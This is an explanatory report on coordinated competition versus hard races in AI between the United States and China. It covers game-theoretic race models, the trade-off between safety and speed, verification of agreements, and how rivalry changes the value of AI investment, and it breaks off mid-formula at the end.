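# Coordinated competition and hard races in AI between major powers, and their effect on investment

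## What coordinated competition and a hard race mean

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments see the technology as a source of economic growth and military strength, and companies in both countries compete for customers, engineers and the specialised chips that AI systems run on. The two countries can compete under rules both accept, or they can race to reach some decisive level of capability first while each tries to hold the other back. A change from one to the other can alter the profits of chip makers, data centres and AI developers, the chance that these businesses lose everything, and the return investors demand for funding them.

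In coordinated competition, states compete but accept some shared limits, information channels or stable trade rules. In a hard race, each state tries to be first, treats its rival's gain as its own loss, and blocks its rival's access to inputs and markets. Neither term has a standard definition. This report treats them as two ends of a scale, and race intensity means how close a rivalry is to the hard-race end.

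Most policy proposals fall between the two. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, warns American policymakers against "picking either unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation". It recommends both diplomatic channels with China on AI and steps to ensure that American resources and technology do not help China's AI development.

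A hard race need not be an arms race in the usual sense. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises the defence analyst Paul Scharre's case against the label. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a countable weapon, and that military spending on it falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks real arms races. He sees something closer to a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Two governments with modest military budgets for AI could still cut each other off from chips and customers, and that may matter more to an investor than the budgets do.

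### Five features that place a rivalry on the scale

| Feature | Nearer coordinated competition | Nearer a hard race |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the rival's inputs and markets | Trade under stable, published rules | Bans, refused licences, retaliation |
| Agreed limits on capability or speed | Some, with a way to check them | None |
| Channels for reporting incidents | Each side can tell the other about accidents | Each side has to guess |
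| The state's role in firms | Firms raise their own money and set their own aims | Governments fund and direct firms towards a national goal |
| Belief about arriving first | Latecomers can still do well | The first to arrive takes nearly everything |

Access is the easiest of these to observe, because governments publish their rules. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, which ban sales of specified technology abroad or require a licence for them, to keep advanced AI chips and chip-making machines from Chinese buyers. It has also put many Chinese companies on its Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. Paul Triolo recounts these measures in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) and notes that by May 2025 China had retaliated with bans on critical minerals and rare earths.

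The United States and China have agreed on few limits. Their presidents pledged in a joint statement "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* treats as a possible model for other military uses of AI. The pledge covers only that use and doesn't limit how capable AI becomes or how fast it is developed. CNAS reports that when the two countries' leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks on AI, which falls some way short of a system for reporting accidents.

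The state's role is harder to interpret. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from CSIS, another Washington institute, describes an American approach in which hopes of imminent productivity gains from the most advanced models shape regulation, infrastructure and support for leading laboratories. China spreads narrower investments across manufacturing and consumer services. Governments can spend public money to compete in a race or as ordinary industrial policy, so the amount means little unless we know what the government is trying to achieve.

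Belief about the prize, the extra gain for whoever arrives first, may drive everything else. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme version a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" CNAS doubts this, because a country that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level performance across a wide variety of tasks, would still have to turn it into wealth and power at an acceptable cost, and might fail. But a government that believes in the prize will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

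These features do not always occur together. *AI's Great Power Paradox*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, notes that the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Yet Rendall and colleagues observe that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls since then, and has allowed conditional sales to China of the H200, a powerful processor from the American company Nvidia. They take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Analysts dispute whether the United States and China are racing at all.

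### Races between states and races between companies

Companies also race each other for revenue, talent and prestige, and would continue to do so even if all diplomatic disputes ended. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) states that the actual race to AGI is mostly among companies headquartered in the United States. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also acknowledges that American companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI.

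The distinction is less clear in practice. The American defence department has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Foreign governments may also see a company's progress as the state's. *Demonstrating Restraint* reports that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers linked the company's capabilities to those of the United States more broadly. Talk of a national race also helps companies at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican saying "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and argues that such talk has led politicians to sacrifice domestic regulation.

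Competition between AI companies and competition between governments can have opposite effects on the same investment. A chip maker gains orders when AI companies try to outbuild one another, but it can lose a whole national market when governments do the same.

### Why rivals race when both would rather not

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of the problem. In each, two states choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will choose. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's, with higher numbers being better. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual payoffs.

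The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, which goes back to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*).

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 when they could each have had 3. Trust doesn't solve this, because if A is confident that B will restrain, A still expects to get 4 by racing and only 3 by restraining.

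The second game, the stag hunt, is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together, though any of them may leave to chase a rabbit.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that racing against a restrained rival now brings 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint. Each side now does best by matching what the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by switching on its own. The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, the bad outcome in which both sides race.

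If B restrains with probability *p*, then in the stag hunt A's average payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is therefore better for A when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's average payoff is still 3*p* from restraint but 1 + 3*p* from racing, so racing is better however much A trusts B.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely when joint restraint brings greater benefits, exploiting the other side brings smaller gains, mutual racing does more harm, and being exploited does less harm. He argued that the fear of exploitation drives the dilemma most strongly. If the payoff for restraint against a racer were 0.5 instead of 0, the trust that the stag hunt requires would fall from one half to one third. A state that can survive being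 cheated has time to wait and see how the other side acts. Jervis also noted that if the same two players face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no known end, racing is no longer the only rational choice.

### Which game are the United States and China playing?

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, compare AI competition to a stag hunt. They argue that a race needs a prize only one side can enjoy, and that AI is not such a prize because anyone can run the openly released models of the Chinese company DeepSeek without using them up. The stag, or reward for cooperating, is partly the profit from commercial development on both sides and partly the avoidance of shared mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one government overestimates the threat from the other. Securing these benefits would take transparency and institutions that can settle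 disputes.

Two countries can both use AI, but this argument doesn't establish what one of them would gain by being far ahead in it. If a long lead brought military dominance, the payoff for racing alone might well be 4.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) address that objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Rivals would then have reason to attack the project before it finished, its builders might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat armies, and whoever ran it could overpower their own country's democracy. These dangers make winning alone look worse than joint restraint, which turns the game into a stag hunt, or what they call a "trust dilemma". Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone,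 1 for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind. With those numbers, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the other side restrains exceeds one in nine, which is why they think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

The opposing view is that each side must race because the other will. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, traces this pressure to the lack of any authority above states, which leads them to rely on their own strength and try to preserve their power relative to others. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, finds that advocates of racing commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did, and that diplomacy would therefore only waste time.

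That claim, if true, justifies racing in both games, since 1 is better than 0 in either table. The disagreement is then more about *p* than about the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a careful government could still decide to build superintelligence. The government sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own system. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it abstains, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement that brought the 20 per cent below 10 would reverse that decision.

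Governments can also overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured the railway. It omitted the case in which neither built.

Probably no single payoff table fits the whole rivalry. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and the same two governments face both. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. The games still help isolate what the two camps disagree about, which is how much a side gains from leading alone and how likely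 the other side is to hold back.

### Present value, required return and hazard

An investment's present value is what someone will pay today for the money it is expected to bring in later. Investors calculate it by discounting each expected future payment at their required return, the average yearly return they demand for holding the asset given its risk. At a required return of 10 per cent, an expected $110 a year from now is worth $100 today.

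Rivalry between great powers adds the possibility that the payments stop for good. Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a disaster or total loss occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. A steady hazard of 2 per cent a year leaves roughly an 82 per cent chance of getting through a decade. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, value AI companies in this way, counting each future profit only in proportion to the probability that no disaster has happened by then. If profit grows at a constant rate, and the required return and hazard are constant too, adding up all future profits gives

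value = profit / (required return + hazard − growth)

where profit is the current yearly figure and the bottom line has to be above zero. In their model the hazard itself changes as AI capability pulls ahead of safety work, so they calculate an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give the same value as the changing one when both firms race from the edge of safety. Saha and Malkiel (2012), in *Valuation of Cash Flows with Time-Varying Cessation Risk*, do something similar for ordinary businesses, folding a changing risk that cash flows cease into an adjusted discount rate.

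One extra percentage point of hazard lowers the value by the same amount as one extra point of required return. But investors' later outcomes differ between the two cases, which matters for interpreting market prices.

If a share is expected to pay $110 in a year and investors require a 10 per cent return, it costs $100. If bad news between two governments then makes investors nervous, and they require 15 per cent while expecting the same payment, the price falls to about $95.65. Existing owners lose more than 4 per cent at once, but anyone who buys at the new price can expect a higher return than before, 15 per cent over the coming year. If the news were instead an export ban that cut the expected payment to $105 and left the required return at 10 per cent, the price would fall to about $95.45, and new buyers could still expect only 10 per cent.

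The first pattern is common in the historical record. *Presidential Address* (Cochrane, 2011) found that in American shares from 1947 to 2009, a dividend yield one percentage point higher (a lower price for the same dividend) was followed by a return nearly four points higher over the next year. The relation accounted for only 9 per cent of the variation in one-year returns. It also covers the whole market through ordinary booms and recessions, so it cannot be used to predict how AI shares would perform in a hard race.

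A rise in hazard works differently again. If the share has a 96 per cent chance of paying $110 and otherwise pays nothing, its price at a required return of 10 per cent is $96. Investors who escape the disaster earn 14.6 per cent and may see the high return as a reward for taking the risk, but the average return, including the total losses, is still 10 per cent.

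## Models of when rivals race and when they hold back

The two-by-two games show why rivals may race when both would rather not, but they leave out how much safety each side gives up, what it knows about the other, and how danger builds over time. Researchers have added these elements in formal models of AI competition. In each model, they make assumptions about the danger of fast development and the rewards of leading, then work out what self-interested rivals would do. None of the models measures the danger, so the results are reliable only if the assumptions are accurate.

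### Giving up safety to gain speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the first formal model of an AI race. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so a less skilled team can beat a more skilled one by taking fewer. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster that harms everyone.

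How much safety a team will sacrifice to win depends on its enmity, meaning how much it minds a rival winning. A team with no enmity values a rival's safe AI as highly as its own, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. A team with complete enmity considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it has little to lose by taking risks to win.

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that, in equilibrium, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To its authors' surprise, the danger also rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is just behind can work out how much safety to give up to stay ahead. With no information about capabilities, it can't tell whether giving up safety would change the result.

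The same trade-off can arise after development, when firms decide which systems to use. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of having AI agents do a task is falling much faster than the cost of having people check the work. Firms can then profit from deploying unchecked systems while everyone else bears part of the risk.

### When restraint becomes stable

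Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team races, and examine only how carelessly each one does so. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that choose whether to accelerate, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND.

The country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both accelerate, or neither does, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which stands for misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

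Suppose one country holds back. By accelerating, the other raises its own chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to it on average, but it also incurs the cost *c*. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the expected gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 60, or 12. A shared cost of 13 is therefore enough to make restraint stable, even though the first country ends up 60 better off than the second. In their summary, Abraham and colleagues compare the cost with the whole first-mover advantage, but under their formula a much smaller cost is enough.

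If racing is dangerous enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game like the stag hunt, where mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Once one country accelerates, both face the danger anyway, so the other gains by accelerating too. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country creates all the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second reckless country added to the danger.

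They also spread the race over many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, and the countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they already have. Each earns *C* if both hold back, while a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. If each country sticks to one course until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

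With the numbers above and a cost of 15, the square bracket equals −3. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint breaks down once a side earns about 0.33 more per round by accelerating alone than it would under joint restraint. These ordinary returns matter more the further off AGI is, so fear of a distant disaster won't stop faster development if it also brings in more revenue.

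Countries have a better chance of both holding back if they can detect acceleration, because each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. If AGI is distant enough, this threat can sustain restraint as long as both countries do better per round when both hold back than when both race.

A state might even hold back regardless of what its rival did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and a safe defeat at 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both states lose *C* if the AI gets out of control, and *C* can be larger than the value of winning. In the model, a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses avoids that risk but is less likely to win.

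For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds. The uncertainty setting measures how often the less capable state would win.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

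Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the thresholds, each does whatever it expects the other to do. Above the upper threshold, both pause without needing to trust each other. Pausing is easier when the prize is smaller or the contest is less predictable.

When one state is ahead, the two can behave differently. If the leader's advantage is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.1, the leader pauses at any positive cost *C*, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races unless *C* exceeds about 3.9.

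These numbers make the case for a moratorium look stronger than it is. In the formulas, one state always obtains superintelligence, and it does so without risk if both states pause. That describes slow, perfectly safe development better than it describes a ban. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes, but this evidence doesn't show what a government would give up to avoid the danger. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

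### Racing and pacing over time

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms can at any moment change the speed at which its capability grows, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). The more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between zero and one, whatever the firms do.

A disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, but only when the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard either stays constant above the threshold or rises as the frontier moves further past it. Firms can avoid the hazard by pacing, which means advancing at the same speed as safety.

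Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by *α*, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them by *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together.

In one example, two firms start level at the safety threshold. The required return is 10 per cent, each firm's profits grow by 4 per cent a year if both race, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both keep pace with safety instead, profits grow by 2 per cent a year with no hazard, and each firm is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5, times its yearly profit. If both race at a constant hazard, each is worth 1/(0.06 + hazard) times its yearly profit.

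| Yearly hazard when racing | Value if both pace | Value if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| 2% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 4% | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| 6% | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Racing and pacing are worth the same at a hazard of 2 per cent. But the table compares joint payoffs, and each firm controls only its own choice. To find what firms would do, Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria, which are Nash equilibria in which each firm's strategy depends only on the current capabilities and safety threshold.

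In the model, whether always racing or permanent pacing is an equilibrium depends on two cut-offs for the hazard. Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 2 per cent here, only racing is an equilibrium. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, only pacing is. Between the two cut-offs, both are. The upper cut-off depends on *α*, which the example has not yet fixed. If a firm's own progress adds 9 per cent to its profits and its rival's takes away 5 per cent, the upper cut-off is 4.5 per cent.

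The cut-offs differ because a firm loses less by slowing when its rival slows too. When both firms slow, each gives up its own growth but avoids the harm from its rival's progress, for a net loss of 4 per cent per unit of capability. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing loses the full 9 per cent.

At a hazard of 4 per cent, the same firm could be worth 12.5 times its profit if the firms pace, or 10 times if they race. The technology, hazard and required return are the same in both cases, and only the firms' expectations of each other differ. A switch from pacing to racing would lower the firm's value by a fifth. At a hazard of 1 per cent, the same switch would raise its value by 14 per cent, though at that hazard the firms would pace only if an outside rule made them. A harder race can therefore help or hurt investors, depending on the hazard, which nobody has measured.

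Firms can also hold back too late. If they are already well above the safety threshold, they have to pause and bear the hazard until safety catches up. In the example with a 4 per cent hazard, two evenly matched firms would do this only if the pause lasted less than about four and a half years, because racing on would be worth more to them than a longer pause.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, a higher required return makes pacing harder, because investors give less weight to the larger dangers that come later. Political tension could therefore encourage racing, even without new government restrictions, if it led investors to demand higher returns.

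These firms care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm a disaster does to everyone else.

### Does it help if rivals can see each other?

AI companies have more capable systems in-house than the public can see. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a new capability stays hidden until the firm deploys it, a fixed time after developing it. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead that its rival cannot close, even if the rival races from the moment it reacts.

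The effect is largest when pacing is only slightly better than racing. With the profit figures above and a hazard of 2.1 per cent, firms can sustain pacing only if capabilities stay hidden for no more than about six months. At 2.5 per cent the limit is about 2.7 years, and at 4 per cent it is more than 18 years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

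Information makes races more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model but discourages cheating in Fudenberg and Koh's, because only in the second can rivals respond to what they learn. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so a team that knows its rival's position can use it to decide how much risk to take, and the rival can't respond. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, so a firm that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. The case for inspections between governments depends on that ability to respond. Publishing a ranking of who is ahead could still do harm if rivals have no way to agree on restraint.

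### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much faster labs move when they compete. His model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

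Gan compares this race with a common rule, which sets one research share for every lab to maximise their combined value.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
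| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In all four cases the labs spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety research. If every lab spent 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 per cent in a race and 4.1 per cent under a common rule. Extra safety spending helps less in a race because the labs respond by moving faster, raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent.

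Gan explains the difference in speed by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, the reduction only has to offset a month's discounting, which is 0.25 per cent. A lab choosing alone bears one third of the damage that its speed does to the three labs' combined value, so it requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 per cent. The risk of losing the prize raises the required reduction to 8.3 per cent.

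The contest for the prize accounts for 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk if Gan removes the contest first, and 39 per cent if Gan first makes each lab bear all the hazard its research adds. The average is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other, since a lab that ignores most of the damage will take larger risks for the same prize.

The results depend heavily on inputs that Gan did not estimate from data. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour. The model therefore can't predict how fast real labs would race.

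If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent. Below a risk of about 11.8 per cent, no contest, however strong, reproduces the assumed behaviour. Gan notes that median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, although the surveys did not cover a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably be more dangerous.

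One lab can't reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. If it adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, which achieves 27 per cent of the reduction that a rule binding all three labs would bring. Safety audits that don't limit speed, like those in the White House Accord of September 2026, do not slow the race in this model.

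Sharing discoveries would work better. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and Gan finds that the labs would slow to the common rule's pace without being forced to. But real companies publish late and keep some work private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### What carries over from companies to countries

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Some of the changes needed to adapt their model to governments favour restraint. For example, a government that expects a disaster to kill its citizens has more to lose than a company that counts only its own future profits.

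States may also care more about their position relative to each other, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model means that *β* is almost as large as *α*. The two sides then gain very little from racing together, so the lower cut-off falls towards zero and pacing becomes possible at almost any hazard. But the upper cut-off doesn't fall with it, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium over a wide range of hazards.

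Secrecy also does more damage in a hard race. Suppose a side's own progress adds 14 per cent and its rival's takes away 10, for a net gain of 4 per cent. At a hazard of 2.5 per cent, the longest delay in detection that pacing can survive falls from about 2.7 years to 1.3. Two states in a hard race could still reach a stable agreement, but they would need to detect violations sooner than two companies would.

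The common rule carries over least well from companies to governments, because a government can impose one on its own companies but no authority can impose one on governments. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a rule that works at home can fail once a foreign rival is racing. If American labs adopted the very slow pace that is best for them in Gan's model without a foreign rival, a rival six months behind would overtake them after about 13.6 months. If they instead kept their lead by holding their research share constant, with safety spending unchanged, even the best such share would leave a 57 per cent chance of a catastrophe somewhere.

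Some domestic rules increase the risk of a catastrophe when a rival is racing. Without a rival, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. With a rival racing, the ceiling raises the global chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the rival catch up.

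The leader has some room to pause alone. Gan assumes that a follower makes about 81 per cent of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. It has fewer ideas left to absorb as the gap closes, so in the model a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. A mutual pause can last longer. A two-year mutual pause would reduce the model's global chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 7 per cent, provided that the first country to finish its takeoff can end the danger from both countries. Without that assumption, the chance falls only to 79 per cent.

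Gan models such an agreement as a prisoner's dilemma with inspections to test whether two countries would keep it. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country caught cheating in time gets only 1.0, because the other starts racing again.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught reaches about 32 per cent, so inspections don't have to be close to perfect. At that rate, a country that cheated anyway would still go undetected about two times in three. Inspections also cost money, and neither country will spend more on them than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. With Gan's assumed inspection costs, the agreement is worth keeping only while each country has at least 6.9 months to respond to cheating.

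The time a follower would need to catch up through a secret programme shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. It falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on the assumption that even a temporary lead is valuable. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats and overtakes a waiting leader still finishes the takeoff second, so if only the final winner mattered, cheating would gain it nothing. The dates also change if governments take the scenario's 75 per cent risk at face value. For the first six months, a race would then be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond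 to cheating, so its threat to race would not be believable. The agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

When rivals are closely matched, the follower can catch up sooner. If it had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection. At the original inspection cost, no agreement could start.

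By this logic, export controls could help an agreement last, even though they are typical of a hard race. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter gives the leader about six more weeks, and halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's ideas gives it almost three more months. But Gan leaves out the cost of these measures and the follower's reaction to them. If a chip ban made China less willing to admit inspectors, six extra weeks would not be worth it.

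## Models of how a race changes the timing and value of an investment

AI suppliers commit money to factories and data centres years before they know what these will earn, and they can't easily sell them for another use. Rivalry between states can change when companies invest and what the finished facilities are worth.

### What a rival does to the value of waiting

A company that can't undo an investment but can choose when to make it may do better to wait, even if the project passes the test business students learn, which is that its expected payments are worth more today than it costs. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) explain why in *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that waits may discover that the project would have lost money, and investing now gives up the chance to avoid that loss. Economists call the right to invest later a real option, by analogy with a financial option to buy a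 share later at a fixed price. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) found that under reasonable assumptions it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a factory built today is worth $1,100 on average, for a gain of $300. If the company waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has risen. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a gain of $850. Since the chance of a rise is one half, the expected gain from waiting, discounted by a year, is $386, which is $86 more than the gain from building now.

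Now suppose that whoever builds first gets the whole market, and that a rival might build during the year. Waiting is still better if the chance that the rival builds is below about 22 per cent. Above that, the company builds at once and settles for $300. Fear of pre-emption then costs its owners more than a fifth of the opportunity's value, even if the rival never builds.

A hard race may also make prices and rules harder to predict, which makes waiting more valuable. If next year's widget price could be either $180 or $20, with the average unchanged, waiting would be worth $536 without a rival. The company would then wait unless the chance of pre-emption exceeded 44 per cent. Pindyck argues that stability and credibility may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives or interest rates. Frequent changes to export rules could therefore delay a factory that a company would otherwise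 build sooner for fear of a foreign competitor.

### When fear of a race keeps both sides waiting

Waiting to invest can still be valuable when firms compete. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two firms, each of which can start a research project at a cost it can't recover. Each active project has a constant chance of success per year, and the first to succeed wins a patent that leaves the other firm with nothing. Until then, the patent's value rises and falls unpredictably.

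Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent, and the patent's value has no upward trend but a volatility of 40 per cent a year. Under Weeds's formulas, a firm without a rival waits until its project is worth about 3.3 times its cost. If a rival has already started and has a 20 per cent chance of success each year, the firm waits only until its project is worth 1.75 times its cost, because the rival may soon win the patent.

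That quick response also makes going first less attractive, because the leader works alone only until its rival joins in, and then either firm could win the patent. If both firms expect this, they may both wait longer to invest than a firm without a rival would. Weeds compares them to distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints for the finish.

Mutual waiting is more likely when the patent's value is volatile, interest rates are high or success takes a long time. When success comes almost immediately, the leader invests as soon as it can break even, and its option to wait is worth nothing. Pre-emption remains an equilibrium even when mutual waiting is one, and it leaves both firms worse off, so they face the same coordination problem as the hunters in a stag hunt.

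If the two firms planned together, they would start one project and add the other later. The first investment would come later than in a pre-emptive race but sooner than if each firm waited for the other. Coordination could therefore spread suppliers' orders over time without necessarily reducing the total, whereas a race would concentrate them in a short period.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

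The firms in this patent race can lose only what they spend. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a catastrophe that harms both sides. Two states decide whether to deploy AGI, which is worth *V* if it is safe. It is safe with probability *q*, which rises with time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each state loses *D*. Deployment costs the leader *I*, and the follower receives a share *S* of the value. The average payoffs are

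leader = (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

follower = *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *q*)*D*, is the same in both lines, because a state suffers just as much whether it or its rival deploys the unsafe system. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's removes it. As long as *S* is below one half, leading is better than following when

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*q*).

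The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this pre-emption threshold. It does affect whether the leader can expect to gain from deploying at all, which requires

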